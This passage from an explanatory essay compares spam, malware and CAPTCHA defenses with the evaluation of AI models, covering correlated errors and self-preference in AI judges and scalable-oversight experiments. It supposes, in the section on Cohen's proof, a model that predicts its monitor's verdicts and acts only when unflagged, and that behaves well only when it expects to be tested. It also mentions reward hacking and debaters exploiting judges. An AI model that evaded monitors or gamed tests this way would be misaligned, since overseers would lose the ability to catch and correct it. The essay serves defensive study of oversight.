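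Reviewers also make mistakes. Suppose that one output in 1,000 is bad, and that reviewers catch 90% of bad outputs but wrongly object to 1% of good ones. They will object to about 1.1% of all outputs, and about eleven of every twelve objections will be mistaken. A second, more careful check can remove many of these false alarms, but neither it nor checking more outputs will catch a failure that no reviewer recognizes. Reviewers already face this problem when judging intent, and they may face it on more tasks if models become more capable than the people checking them.

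Spot checks are therefore equivalent to Hotmail's survey only when checking takes little effort and the reviewer can recognize the failure. They can still be better than the spam button, because a random sample includes outputs that nobody complained about.

### Letting users report failures

As in security, user reports can help AI developers find failures when users can see the failure and have a reason to report it. Someone whose AI-written program crashes knows that something went wrong, much as the recipient of spam does. But reports don't show how often failures occur, so the developer also needs labels for a random sample of outputs, including ones the evaluator approved.

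The lesson is misleading for honesty and intent, because users don't notice a successful deception, so a lack of complaints is no evidence that a model is honest. Developers can learn more by checking concrete consequences and by testing whether their auditors can find planted behaviors, but neither method shows how often a model deceives people undetected.

Developers also have to be careful about training on user reports. Email providers can safely retrain their filters on users' complaints because spammers still have to deliver advertisements that recipients don't want. But a model rewarded for avoiding complaints may learn to give wrong answers that users like. Users are then part of the evaluator, and the developer needs another source of labels to find the errors they miss.

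## Training data and errors shared by generator and evaluator

When human labels cost too much, developers often use a second AI model to look for the first one's errors. The second model can only find errors that it doesn't make itself. For example, a model summarising a news report might add a company's founding date and get it wrong. If the second model learned the same wrong date from the same web pages, it will pass the summary.

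### Three kinds of sharing

A generator and an evaluator may have learned from the same text, since most large language models are trained on much of the public web. If so, they pick up many of the same false claims and have similar gaps in knowledge, and the evaluator tends to be wrong on the topics where the generator is wrong.

The generator and evaluator may also share a base model, the pretrained network that developers adapt for particular jobs. Two models adapted from the same base share habits of phrasing and reasoning as well as facts. The evaluator may therefore rate an answer highly because it resembles what the evaluator would have written.

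Training an evaluator on the generator's outputs can reduce the evaluator's mistakes. When a reward model is trained on people's comparisons of the policy's answers, its training data resembles the answers it will score, and people, not the policy, supply the labels. But if the labels come from the generator or a closely related model, the evaluator learns to treat the generator's errors as correct. Malware detectors similarly learned their own errors when researchers retrained them on their own verdicts.

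Spammers and filter makers have much less in common. A filter learns from mail that recipients have sorted, most of which spammers never see. The two sides also have different goals, so a spammer's mistake rarely looks right to a filter maker. Spammers who forged Outlook message identifiers got the format wrong, and SpamAssassin's developers wrote a rule to detect the error. The developers would have missed it if they had learned the same wrong format.

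### Many machines with the same software

Software monoculture, in which many computers run the same program and so have the same flaws, is the security precedent that does resemble AI. In January 2003, the Slammer worm used one flaw in Microsoft's database software to infect about 75,000 machines, most of them within ten minutes. In July 2024, a faulty update to CrowdStrike's security software crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate. No attacker caused the crashes, and the software that failed was itself a defense. A spare computer running the same software was not a real backup, because the same update could crash it too.

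*Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) credits Kleinberg and Raghavan with formalising the idea for algorithms in 2021. They showed that a scoring rule can look best to each organisation that adopts it, yet leave society worse off because the organisations' failures coincide.

Copies of one AI model come closest to the software case. If N forecasters' errors all have the same variance and a pairwise correlation of ρ, averaging their forecasts is worth as much as averaging

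N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

independent ones. In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026), the correlation between copies of a model was about 0.68, so ten copies were worth about 1.4 independent forecasters. By the same formula, even a million copies would be worth less than 1.5. A developer who asks the same judge ten times therefore gets steadier marks but very little protection against its blind spots.

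### Similarity corrected for accuracy

Different models aren't identical programs, so it takes measurement to find out how far they fail together. Counting how often they agree doesn't work, because two accurate models agree on most questions simply by being right. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, proposed a measure called CAPA that subtracts this expected agreement:

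κ = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp)

The observed agreement, c_obs, is how often the models would choose the same answer if each drew its answers according to its own probabilities. The expected agreement, c_exp, is what two independent models of the same accuracy would reach. For multiple-choice questions with k options, and models that on average give probabilities a₁ and a₂ to the right answer,

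c_exp = a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂) / (k − 1).

The first term covers agreement on the right answer, and the second covers chance agreement on a wrong one, assuming each model's errors are spread evenly over the wrong options.

Suppose two models agree on 75% of four-option questions. If each is 80% accurate, the expected agreement is 0.64 + 0.04/3, or about 65%, and κ is 0.28. If each is 50% accurate, the expected agreement is 33% and κ is 0.63. The same raw agreement is therefore much stronger evidence of similarity for the less accurate pair.

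Goel and colleagues used this measure to study nine AI judges and 39 models. Each model answered the same questions twice, once as multiple choice and once as free text. The multiple-choice answers gave the models' true accuracy and their similarity to each judge. The judges then marked the free-text answers right or wrong without an answer key. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, marked as correct 71% of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. On multiple choice, the smaller Qwen model was right 41% of the time and the Llama model 51%.

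Goel and colleagues found that all nine judge models they tested gave higher marks to models more like themselves. This was partly because more accurate models also resembled the judges more, but similarity and marks still had correlations of 0.35 to 0.65 after accuracy was held constant. Excluding a judge's own answers therefore doesn't remove the bias, because it extends to other models with similar errors. All nine judges date from 2024, and the effect tended to be weaker in the larger ones, so its size in current models is uncertain.

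The researchers also sorted 130 models into five bands by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in the same band. The more accurate models made mistakes that were more alike. If this continues, AI evaluators will become less independent of generators just as people find it harder to check either. *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (2026) found the most overlap in failures among weaker models, which seems to contradict the trend, but it apparently didn't correct for accuracy. It divided the failures shared by two models by all the failures of either. By this measure, two independent models that each fail 80% of questions would overlap by two-thirds, and two that each fail 20% would overlap by one-ninth.

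### Agreement on wrong answers

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) uses a simpler measure, which is how often two models choose the same answer when both are wrong. The study covers multiple-choice answers from 349 models on a Hugging Face leaderboard and 71 on Stanford's Helm leaderboard, as well as 20 models' ratings of how well résumés fitted job descriptions. On Helm, pairs of models that were both wrong agreed 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had guessed at random among the wrong answers. On the Hugging Face questions, most of which had ten options, the figures were 42% and 13%.

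Coming from the same company raised agreement between two models by about 7 percentage points on Hugging Face and 2 on Helm. Having the same base architecture raised it by about 8 points on Hugging Face, the only dataset with that information. These effects are modest, because a typical Hugging Face pair with neither in common still gave the same wrong answer on roughly 40% of the questions both got wrong. Using a judge from another company would therefore probably reduce shared errors only slightly. As in Goel and colleagues' study, more accurate models also made more similar errors.

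Kim and colleagues then used one model as the judge, with its answers as the answer key for the others. When the judge and another model had made the same mistake, the judge marked it correct. Judges therefore overstated the accuracy of models weaker than themselves, especially models from the same company or family. They understated the accuracy of stronger models, because they marked correct answers wrong when they had got the question wrong themselves.

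The effect of sharing a model family is less clear in other work. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) tested small models on rough numerical estimates and found that they tended to err on the same questions in the same direction. Errors were not distinguishably more alike within a family than across families. The paper lists similar training text, the design of the questions and mistakes in the answer key as possible causes of the shared errors. If the key is wrong, two models that both give the true answer will appear to have made the same error.

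### Hard questions or common blind spots

Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, challenge these findings, including Garg's own. They point out that even independent models will make correlated errors if some questions are harder than others. When they allowed for difficulty, the excess correlation on Helm shrank greatly, and for some pairs of models it became slightly negative. On Hugging Face some of it remained, and models clustered by family and contributor.

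But Jo and colleagues had to estimate difficulty from the models' own answers. If every model fails the same questions because of a shared blind spot, the analysis classifies those questions as hard. They demonstrated this by analysing only OpenAI's models, which then seemed almost uncorrelated. The correlation reappeared as they added models from other companies, some of which could answer the questions. They conclude that the Helm data can't establish whether its models fail independently.

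*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found that the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions had correlations of 0.74 to 0.82, and it offers overlapping training text as one explanation. The paper measured each error as the forecast minus the outcome. If three good forecasters all give an event a 70% chance and it doesn't happen, they all have the same error even if they share no flaw. The correlations are therefore little help in estimating how much training data contributes to the models' shared errors.

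Two evaluators that miss the same outputs give less protection than their separate error rates suggest, whether those outputs are hard for every evaluator or only for models with similar training. The cause matters less to developers than to researchers, but it does affect the remedy. An evaluator with different training may catch outputs that similarly trained evaluators miss, but it won't help with outputs that are hard for any evaluator.

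Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, looked for pairs of models that would fail more independently. They compared 38 models' answers to open-ended prompts, using data compression to detect writing patterns that two models shared. On separate benchmarks, their chance-corrected measure of shared failure was 0.167 for the pairs that wrote most alike and 0.086 for the least alike. Choosing dissimilar models may therefore roughly halve shared failure, but they haven't tested whether systems built from such models perform better.

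### Judges that prefer their own answers

A judge and a generator have the most in common when they are the same model. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, on 620 questions from practising US doctors. Each model answered every question and then ranked all eight answers without knowing who wrote them. The study compared each judge's ranking of its own answer with the average ranking the other seven gave that answer, so a model would not appear biased just for ranking its own good answers highly.

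All eight AI judges ranked their own answers higher than the other seven judges did, by 1.22 places on average. The bias ranged from 0.32 places for the smaller Qwen model to 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Naming the models reduced it by 0.09 places, so hiding names offers little protection. However, doctors had not finished reviewing the answers, so a judge that disagreed with the other AI models about its own answer might sometimes have been right.

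*Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov et al., 2026) argues that earlier studies mistook poor judgement for self-preference. A judge that couldn't answer a question may also be unable to recognize the right answer, and might choose its own wrong one almost at random. As a control, the study measured how often the same judge chose another model's wrong answer to the same question. On a general-knowledge benchmark, Qwen2.5-72B preferred its own wrong answers 62% of the time, only 19 percentage points above the control. Across 37,448 comparisons, just 10.4% of the measured bias exceeded the control, though some models and tasks still showed a clear excess.

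This is a good reason to doubt that judges favor their own work by much. It's less reassuring about their reliability, because the control subtracts every case in which a judge is equally likely to accept another model's wrong answer. Some of those cases may be the shared errors that Kim and colleagues measured. A false summary that passes the judge is the same problem for a developer whichever model wrote it.

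*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) found no self-preference when judges didn't know whose work they were marking. The judges marked selections instead of written text, which removed stylistic clues. Whoever had made a selection, it scored higher when labelled as the judge's own and lower when labelled as another's. Ansari and colleagues' judges read full answers, so style and ideas of what a good answer contains could explain why their bias persisted without names. However, the two studies used different tasks, and neither establishes the cause.

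### Estimating missed cases from two detectors

The overlap between two detectors can be used to estimate how many cases both missed, but common errors can ruin the estimate. Suppose one detector flags 40 bad outputs, another flags 30, and 12 are on both lists. Assume every flag is correct. The second detector caught 12 of the first one's 40, or 30%. If the detectors are independent, it should also have caught about 30% of all bad outputs, and since it caught 30, there must be about 100:

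40 × 30 / 12 = 100.

Together the detectors found 40 + 30 − 12 = 58, so they missed 42.

Now suppose that the true number is still 100, but shared errors raise the overlap to 24. The formula gives 40 × 30 / 24 = 50. The detectors have found 46 different cases, so a developer would conclude that only 4 remain, when there are 54. The larger overlap makes detection look much more complete, even though the two detectors together now catch fewer cases.

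Differences in difficulty alone can produce this result. Suppose that neither detector can detect 50 of the 100 cases, and that they independently catch 80% and 60% of the other 50. They will flag 40 and 30 cases, with an expected overlap of 50 × 0.8 × 0.6 = 24. The formula then gives a total of 40 × 30 / 24 = 50, which omits every case that neither detector can detect. If two AI judges learned from similar text, the estimate is likely a minimum. Detectors that specialise in different kinds of failure can produce an overestimate, because their lists overlap too little.

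### Knowledge that helps an evaluator

An evaluator needs much of the generator's knowledge to understand what the generator is doing. This limits how far a developer can avoid shared errors by choosing an evaluator as unlike the generator as possible. An evaluator that has never seen a programming language can't find a security hole in code written in that language, and one that doesn't know a field's conventions may not notice when a generator departs from them.

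Roytburg and colleagues note that many earlier studies found judges to be more accurate on tasks they could do well themselves. In Kim and colleagues' study, judges failed to credit stronger models for correct answers to questions the judges would have got wrong. Familiarity with a particular generator can also help. The RADAR detector, trained on one paraphraser's rewrites, was better than its rivals at catching rewrites by another paraphraser.

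The evidence on recognition is more mixed. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), judges showed stronger self-preference for outputs they recognized as their own, especially in programming. A judge that can tell where an output came from may therefore be more lenient towards it. None of these experiments tests whether a closely related judge is better at noticing misbehavior that a generator is trying to hide, which is where the objection would matter most.

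Goel and colleagues trained stronger models on labels from weaker ones, using 12 pairs of models and 15 language tasks. The stronger model improved more on tasks where the two had initially made less similar errors, even after allowing for the difference in their accuracy. These results suggest that an evaluator has to know something about the task, but is more useful if it also knows things the generator doesn't. A developer can't easily remove the errors two models share and keep the knowledge they share, because a model may have learned both from the same text.

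### Whether to use several layers of defense

Security engineers recommend several layers of defense so that an attack that gets past one may still fail at the next. If three layers each miss 10% of bad outputs independently, only 0.1% get past all three. Suppose instead that each layer still misses 10%, but 5% of bad outputs are undetectable by any layer and the layers fail independently on the rest. Then just over 5% get past all three, about fifty times as many, and a fourth layer of the same kind would make almost no difference.

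Layering has worked in security largely because the layers examine different things. An email provider can block an internet address without reading the message, and the malware pipeline described earlier checks byte patterns, then code, then behavior. Disguising a file's bytes doesn't change what the program does when it runs. Three AI judges reading the same summary all examine the same thing, even if they come from three companies. Tieman and Markou write that a reviewer with the same weaknesses adds nominal redundancy without adding another line of defense.

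*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) gives an example of how little combining many models can help. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. Models that failed on the same question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. This is stronger evidence against voting than against layers, because a layered defense can block an output when any one layer flags it, and at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. But if any of 15 judges could block an output, and each wrongly rejected 1% of good outputs independently of the others, the system would reject about 14% of good outputs.

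The lesson therefore holds for AI training when the layers use different evidence, such as unit tests, an AI judge and a person who checks the source. It is misleading when a developer adds more language models that read the same text and then multiplies their error rates. Developers can better estimate the protection by planting known failures and counting how many get past all the layers. That estimate will still be too optimistic if they plant only the kinds of failures that the evaluators already recognize.

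## Attackers and defenders of equal capability

Even an evaluator that shares none of the generator's errors can miss a bad output if it isn't capable enough to recognize one. Spammers and filter designers were people of roughly equal ability, as were malware authors and antivirus analysts. AI developers can't assume this balance, because the evaluator may be a smaller or older model than the one in training, or a person who knows less about the subject than the model does.

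Capability here has to mean ability at a particular task. Producing an output that passes is a different skill from checking whether an output should pass. A generator that is much better than the detector at producing such outputs may gain nothing from that lead if checking is easy enough.

### When checking is easier than producing

A few lines of code can check that each row, column and box of a finished Sudoku grid contains every digit from 1 to 9 once and that the grid keeps the original clues. Finding the solution may take a long search, but even a very capable solver can't get a wrong grid past this checker. Similarly, a mathematician may need years to find a formal proof, but a simple program can then verify every step.

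Once somebody has found an input that triggers a fault in a program, anyone can easily confirm the fault by running the program on that input. It is very hard to confirm that a program has no faults. A program that takes two 32-bit numbers has 2^64 possible inputs, and a tester who tried a billion of them every second would need about 585 years to try them all. Someone who wants to hide a fault needs only one of those inputs to trigger it.

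A persuasive essay may offer no such test. Readers who don't know the facts have to judge the argument by how convincing it is, which is what the writer is trying to increase. A more capable writer can keep making the argument more convincing, while readers get no better at noticing when they have been misled.

In 2003, von Ahn and colleagues remarked that the best programs for writing text are usually closely related to the best programs for deciding whether text makes sense. If that still holds, progress in AI writing should also improve AI programs that judge writing, but it doesn't make them better at judging than other programs are at writing.

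### A defense built on a capability gap

CAPTCHAs openly relied on a difference in capability between people and programs. The website's own program didn't need to be able to read distorted words, because it already had the answers.

CAPTCHA's designers admitted that they could never prove that every program would fail the test, because the human brain is itself a kind of program and it passes. They instead borrowed an idea from cryptography and based the test on a problem that experts had failed to solve. The test would then keep bots out unless someone wrote a program that solved the problem, which would advance AI research.

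Even if this argument is right, a CAPTCHA may not last. Von Ahn and colleagues observed that most precisely stated AI problems had eventually been solved. They also pointed out that users of encryption can switch to a longer key if computers become able to break a code, whereas a CAPTCHA has no equivalent setting. Asking for several correct answers helps only while people are better at the puzzles than programs.

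By 2023 that was no longer true of the common types. In *An Empirical Study & Evaluation of Modern CAPTCHAs*, Searles, Nakatsuka and colleagues (2023) had 1,400 people solve 14,000 puzzles of types then used on popular websites, and compared the results with the fastest attacks other researchers had published.

| Puzzle | People's time | People's accuracy | Bots' time | Bots' accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
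| Distorted text | 9–15 seconds | 50–84% | Under 1 second | 99.8% |
| Choosing images (reCAPTCHA) | 15–26 seconds | 81% | 17.5 seconds | 85% |
| Choosing images (hCAPTCHA) | 18–32 seconds | 71–81% | 14.9 seconds | 98% |
| Sliding a puzzle piece (Geetest) | 28–30 seconds | Not available | 5.3 seconds | 96% |

The comparison is rough because the bots' figures come from separate studies, which may have used different versions of the puzzles. The figures for text also understate people's accuracy. They measure how often participants gave the same answer to the same puzzle, and average agreement rose from 65% to 85% when the researchers ignored capital letters. The bots' lead on text is still too large for this to explain.

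Asking for more answers would now make matters worse. If people solve 81% of puzzles and bots solve 98%, a website that sets three puzzles and requires two correct answers admits about 91% of people and 99.9% of bots.

### Puzzles that still separate people from AI agents

Many earlier bots had to be trained on one type of puzzle, whereas a general-purpose AI agent can attempt puzzles without special training. In May 2025 the best agent in *Open CaptchaWorld* solved 40.0% of the puzzles, while people solved 93.3%. About a year later, *HLL* (Song, Su and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on ten other families of puzzles, and the best, Claude Opus 4.6, solved 90.0%. The two benchmarks use different puzzles, so the difference between 40% and 90% doesn't measure how fast agents improved.

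The averages hide large differences between puzzles. Four of the eight models in Song and colleagues' study read distorted text perfectly. The best of them scored only 55.5% when it had to click icons in a given order, and the best average on harder versions of five puzzles was 62%. *COGNITION* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models on 18 types of puzzle and found a similar division. When a puzzle mainly required recognizing an object, the models could solve it about as quickly and cheaply as people. They did badly when they had to mark an exact position, click things in sequence or count objects in a cluttered picture. When the researchers added precise positioning and counting to a puzzle that models had solved more than 95% of the time, the success rate fell to zero.

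Motion produces the widest gap between people and AI agents. For *Invisible in Space, Visible in Time*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) made short videos of moving dots in which a word, an object or a walking figure appears only because its dots move differently from the background, so a single frame reveals very little. People chose the right answer from six options 99.6% of the time. The best agent did so 16.8% of the time, compared with 16.7% for guessing. Performance on a version without the moving background indicated that the camouflage caused most of the difficulty, rather than the browser or the answer format.

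These results are for models from late 2025 and early 2026, and Zhang and colleagues don't claim that machines will always fail. A test that defeats today's agents may not defeat them for long once somebody works on beating it. In *CAPTCHAs in the Agentic Era*, Salman and Bicakci (2026) simulated a year in which a CAPTCHA operator introduced new countermeasures every month, and their solver recovered after every one.

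Websites can't keep bots out just by making CAPTCHAs harder, since people have to solve them too. In a follow-up study by Searles and colleagues, 174 of 574 paid participants gave up before the end.

The CAPTCHA record is therefore a warning for anyone whose plan to supervise AI depends on people staying better than models at some task. The warning is stronger for training, because a policy trained against a judge it could fool keeps what it learned after the developer replaces the judge. By contrast, von Ahn and colleagues noted that a program that breaks a CAPTCHA tomorrow does no harm to the accounts the CAPTCHA protected yesterday.

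### How simple filters held off clever spammers

In spam filtering, by contrast, a very simple program held off much cleverer opponents. The filter could work by counting words, without understanding the messages, because an email provider handles mail for millions of people while a spammer sees little beyond their own campaign. One recipient's complaint can also protect everyone else who is about to receive the same message.

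If a spammer sends a million copies of an advertisement and one in a thousand recipients reports it, a provider that blocks any message after 50 reports will let through about 50,000 copies, or 5% of the campaign. If the spammer could write a million messages with nothing in common, the provider might never collect 50 reports about any of them. The filter relies on repetition, so it offers no such protection against a fraudster who writes one careful email to one company's accountant.

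AI training involves a lot of repetition. A summariser that has learned to invent figures will do so in thousands of summaries, and a short program that looks up each summary's numbers in the original report would expose the habit without understanding either text. Developers can therefore find a model's habits using evaluators much less capable than the model being trained. Looking for patterns doesn't prevent a harmful act that a model commits only once, because the damage is done before there is a pattern to find.

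### A program that does the opposite of the verdict

People sometimes cite a result from the early days of computer viruses to argue that no detector can ever win. Cohen (1984), in *Cure of Computer Viruses*, considered whether a detector could examine any program and correctly decide whether it was a virus, meaning a program that infects other programs. His argument is short:

1. Assume that such a detector exists, and call it D.
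2. Write a program C that includes a copy of D and runs it on C's own code.
3. Design C to do nothing if D returns "virus" and to infect other programs if D returns "not a virus".
4. If D returns "virus", C infects nothing, so D was wrong. If D returns "not a virus", C infects other programs, so D was wrong again.

No detector can therefore be right about every possible program. The argument applies however capable the detector is, but it requires that C has access to D and can act after seeing D's verdict.

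The proof doesn't show how often a detector will be wrong about the programs it checks in practice. Cohen concluded that for any particular virus there is a detector that can catch it, and that for any particular detector there is a virus that can get past it. He suggested that defenders might accept some errors of both kinds. For example, a detector could flag every program that contains a copy of the detector. It would then never miss C, but it would also raise some false alarms. C is also harmless whenever D flags it, so a detector can be wrong about a program and still prevent it from doing damage.

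An AI model could do something similar without a copy of its evaluator if it could predict the evaluator's verdicts. This might be easier for a model that shares its evaluator's training and so many of its mistakes. For example, a monitor might flag 90 of the 100 harmful actions open to a model. If the model predicts each verdict correctly 95% of the time and acts only when it predicts that the monitor won't flag the action, it takes on average 9.5 of the 10 actions that the monitor would miss and 4.5 of the 90 that it would flag. The monitor then catches 4.5 of 14 attempts, or 32%, instead of the 90% that the developer might have expected.

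Even so, slightly fewer harmful actions get through than before, 9.5 instead of 10, because the model gave up on nearly all the rest. Prediction becomes much more dangerous if the model can keep generating new actions until it predicts that one will pass. About 68 of every 100 actions it then takes will get past the monitor.

Tests are also less informative when a model can predict whether it will be caught. A model that behaves well whenever it predicts that misbehavior would be caught will pass every test it recognizes as a test, so those results won't distinguish it from a model that always behaves well.

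Experiments are needed to measure how accurately real models can predict their evaluators, because this can't be derived from Cohen's proof. The agents in the Hugging Face incident spent days preparing for a check that OpenAI had never implemented, so their predictions were far from perfect. Developers can also make prediction harder by choosing at random, after the model has acted, which actions an expert will review. The model then can't predict which actions will be reviewed, though it can still infer that most won't be.

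### Weaker models overseeing stronger ones

AI researchers use the term scalable oversight for methods of supervising systems that are more capable than their supervisors. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to measure how success depends on the gap. They treated oversight as a game between a Guard, which does the overseeing, and a Houdini, which tries to defeat it. They gave each model two ratings for each game, one as Guard and one as Houdini, using the Elo system from chess. If the ratings are E_G and E_H, the Guard's chance of winning is

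p = 1 / (1 + 10^((E_H − E_G)/400)).

When the Guard and the Houdini have equal ratings, the Guard wins half of the games. It wins about 24% if the Houdini is rated 200 points higher, and about 9% if the Houdini is rated 400 points higher.

The formula uses a model's rating in the particular game, which may depend a lot or hardly at all on its general ability. In one of the researchers' test games, two players take turns adding between 1 and 4 to a running total, and whoever reaches 21 wins. The first player is certain to win by always leaving the total at 1, 6, 11 or 16. Even a far more capable opponent cannot beat a model that moves first and knows this strategy, nor can it beat the Sudoku checker.

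Engels and colleagues then studied four games closer to real oversight. In Mafia, a group tries to identify a hidden enemy among its members. In Debate, a judge reads two opposing arguments and chooses a side. In Backdoor Code, one model hides a fault in a program and another looks for it. In Wargames, a monitor tries to stop a simulated AI from escaping.

The researchers used the results to estimate how well nested oversight would work. In this scheme, a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then becomes the trusted overseer of an even stronger one. For a total gap of 400 points in general ability, the estimated success rates were 51.7% for Debate, 13.5% for Mafia, 10.0% for Backdoor Code and 9.4% for Wargames. All four rates were lower for larger gaps. The researchers calculated these rates from fitted lines and did not observe them at that gap. A judge who guesses between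 two sides is right half the time, so the Debate figure is less impressive than it looks beside the others.

Nesting helps only when the game already favours the Guard. If each point of general ability adds one point of skill at the game, and the Guard has no built-in advantage, one step across a 400-point gap succeeds 9% of the time. Two 200-point steps each succeed 24% of the time, and both have to work, so the overall success rate is about 6%. If the rules instead give the Guard a 400-point advantage, one step succeeds 50% of the time, two steps about 58% (0.76 × 0.76), and four steps 52%.

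In Debate, more capable judges did better, but more capable debaters were no harder to judge. In Backdoor Code, general ability helped the Houdinis more than the Guards, mainly because stronger models more often produced a working backdoor. Among working backdoors, those from stronger models were no harder to detect. However, the backdoors were often obvious to people, and the models date from 2025 or earlier. Engels and colleagues also warn that advanced debaters might cooperate to deceive the judge.

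### Newer experiments with debate

Debate is meant to make answers easier to check by giving an opposing debater a reason to point out flaws, so the judge doesn't have to find them alone. This works best when a flaw is easy to confirm once pointed out, such as an input that makes a program fail. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) notes that AI critics have helped people find flaws in summaries and code, but also report problems that don't exist.

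In the most recent large test, people did better than AI models at judging debates. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argue for opposite statements about little-known scientific and technological developments. The human judges had no expertise in the subject, and about half began with a false belief about it. Reading a debate raised their accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. When a single AI adviser argued for one answer, which was wrong half the time, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change that could easily be due to chance.

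This is encouraging evidence for debate, but a judge who guessed would be right 50% of the time, so 57.6% is a weak basis for rewarding a model. Combining several people's votes, with more weight on the more confident ones, raised accuracy to 65.3%.

The results for AI judges were mixed. When the researchers didn't give them a starting belief, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4% and lowered Claude Sonnet 4's from 85.3% to 78.9%, although Claude's drop could be due to chance. Both models already knew most of the answers, so these results are weak evidence of how debate would affect AI judges that don't. Adding more AI judges didn't significantly improve accuracy.

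A different format may suit weak judges better. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) had two AI advisers work through their disagreement step by step instead of trying to win. Compared with debate, this improved the weakest judge's results by 6.3% on average but worsened two stronger judges' results by 3.7% and 2.8%. The comparison used a single pair of advisers and couldn't be repeated with a second pair because the judges there were too similar in ability. An agreed answer may be easier to follow, but two advisers who share a false belief will agree on it.

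The debaters in these experiments weren't learning from the judge's decisions, so they lacked the pressure that training adds. Carro and colleagues cite two 2026 studies that trained models this way. In one, debate reduced reward hacking compared with ordinary training on an AI judge's feedback. In the other, training with a weaker AI judge improved accuracy in mathematics, but the debaters learned to exploit the judge.

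A developer can rely on a weaker evaluator for tasks where the evaluator can confirm each answer or each flaw for itself, but should expect it to become less reliable as the policy improves if it has to judge answers by how convincing they sound. The evidence above doesn't support a general rule that a weaker evaluator must fail, or that debate will prevent the failure.

### Whether to verify origin instead of content

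CAPTCHA designers' experience suggests that a defender who is losing a contest over content should check something else, such as how a visitor solved the puzzle. When Song and colleagues also required clicks and mouse movements that fitted a genuine solution, Claude Opus 4.6's success rate on the same eight families of puzzles fell from 88.0% to 23.8%, and the best model reached 45.0%. But a program can learn to imitate mouse movements too.

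Defenders can make a bigger change by verifying identity or origin. A website can link each account to a phone number or a bank card. A newspaper can attach a digital signature to its articles, which software can check against the newspaper's public key. Forging the signature requires the newspaper's secret key, so writing more like a journalist doesn't help. The defender can also make forgery harder by using a longer key, an option that von Ahn and colleagues said CAPTCHAs lack. Attackers can still steal keys or buy other people's accounts, so the defense depends on how carefully people look after both.

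This lesson applies well to bots. Criminals have long paid people to solve CAPTCHAs for them, so proof that a visitor is human was never quite what websites needed. A limit on accounts per verified person works whether a person or a program fills in the form. It also allows websites to admit AI agents acting for real customers, whereas a puzzle designed to stop every program would block them. However, visitors lose some of their anonymity, and people without a phone or bank account may lose access.

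The lesson applies only partly to AI-written text. As AI writing becomes more like human writing, a detector has fewer differences to detect, while a signature remains as easy to check. But a signature only shows who vouches for a text, and an author can sign an essay that an AI model wrote. A missing signature is only weak evidence of AI use, because most human writing doesn't have one. A magazine that verifies its contributors can hold them responsible for what they submit, but it won't know which of them used AI.

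A developer training its own model gains least from records of origin, because it already knows where every answer came from. A signature on each summary would certify that the summariser wrote it, even if the summary contained invented figures. An answer's honesty depends on how it relates to the facts and to what the model had reason to believe, and a record of origin contains neither. Such records can confirm that a document the model cites is genuine, but someone still has to compare the answer with the document and be capable enough to notice a mismatch.

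## What passing the detector costs the attacker

An attacker who could get past a detector may still have no reason to. Spam that reaches an inbox has to persuade somebody to buy something, and malware that reaches a computer has to run. Changes that fool a detector can make the spam less persuasive or break the malware, which limits how much the attacker can change.

### The payload constraint

A spammer who replaces half the letters in an advertisement with symbols may get it past a filter that looks for certain words. But some recipients won't be able to read it and others will take it for a fraud, so fewer people respond as the disguise gets heavier.

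The constraint on malware authors is closer to all-or-nothing, because an altered program usually either still does its damage or doesn't. But they also have more room to make changes, since many of the bytes in a file don't affect what the program does. That is why attackers in the Gmail study could mislead the detector with files that still worked.

For spam, the trade-off fits in one formula:

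expected profit = N × d × r × m − C

Here N is the number of messages sent, d the share that reach an inbox, r the share of delivered messages that lead to a sale, m the margin on each sale and C the cost of the campaign. The table uses invented numbers to compare a plain message with a disguised one.

| | Plain message | Disguised message |
|---|---|---|
| Messages sent | 100 million | 100 million |
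| Delivered | 2 million (2%) | 6 million (6%) |
| Sales per delivered message | 1 in 50,000 | 1 in 200,000 |
| Sales | 40 | 30 |
| Income at $40 a sale | $1,600 | $1,200 |
| Cost | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Profit | $600 | $200 |

Disguising the spam triples the number of messages delivered but cuts the spammer's profit by two-thirds. Even if the disguise added no cost, it would raise profit only if the response rate per delivered message stayed above a third of its old level. Someone who looked only at the filter's miss rate would wrongly conclude that the spammer was better off.

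### Twenty-eight sales

In 2008, researchers measured how often spam led to a sale by infiltrating Storm, a network of hijacked computers that sent spam, and changing the links in some of its messages to point to harmless copies of the advertised websites. Almost 350 million emails for an online pharmacy, sent over 26 days, brought 28 visitors to the purchase page, or one per 12.5 million messages. This rate combines d and r. The orders would have totaled $2,731.88.

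The researchers estimated that they had seen about 1.5% of Storm's activity, which would put the whole network's pharmacy income at roughly $7,000 a day. Spammers typically had to share such income with the online store. At the going rate of a little under $80 per million messages, sending the 350 million messages would have cost more than $25,000, far more than the campaign earned. The researchers suspected that Storm's operators were advertising for themselves, using computers they had already hijacked. If so, the profit may have been small enough for a slight extra cost to matter. However, this was only one campaign, and the researchers warned against applying its sales rate to others.

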